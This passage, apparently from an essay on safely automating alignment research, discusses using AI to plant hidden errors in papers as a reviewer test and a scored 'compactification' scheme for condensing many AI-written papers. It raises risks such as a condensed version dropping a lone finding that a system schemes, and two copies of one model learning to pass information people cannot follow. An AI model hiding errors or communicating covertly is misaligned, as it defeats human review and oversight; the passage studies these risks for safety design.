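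Researchers could also have one team use an AI to hide errors in papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. Planted errors may not resemble natural ones, but the exercise would give a first estimate of how often reviewers miss mistakes. Many of these tests are ordinary experiments, so agents could run them. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* recommends something similar.

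### Compressing a body of research

Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification," in which an agent writes a few new papers that capture the lessons of thousands of AI-written ones. Reviewers would then not have to read the whole collection or trust an agent's selection from it.

This method differs from ordinary summarization because the summary is scored. Suppose agents have produced 300 papers. One agent condenses them into three, and a separate agent reads only those three and tries to predict the conclusions of the original 300. The more conclusions it predicts correctly, the higher the first agent's score, and developers can train the first agent to raise that score. People then review three papers instead of 300 and have far fewer connections between results to work out.

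Compression might even expose a shared assumption. If 200 papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, stating that theory is an efficient way to help the reader predict all 200 conclusions. Reviewers would then see the theory and could question it. Nobody has shown that this would happen. A high score also wouldn't mean that the theory was true, because the reader is scored on predicting the papers' conclusions, whether or not they are right.

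The score also gives too little weight to rare warnings. If 299 papers conclude that a system is safe and one finds that it schemes, a condensed version that leaves out the exception can still score 99.7%. Developers could give alarming results more weight, but someone would have to decide which results are alarming. The writer and the reader, especially if they are copies of one model, might also learn to pass information in ways that people can't follow. Testing the condensed papers on human readers as well would help catch this, but it would take up some of the time that compression was supposed to save.
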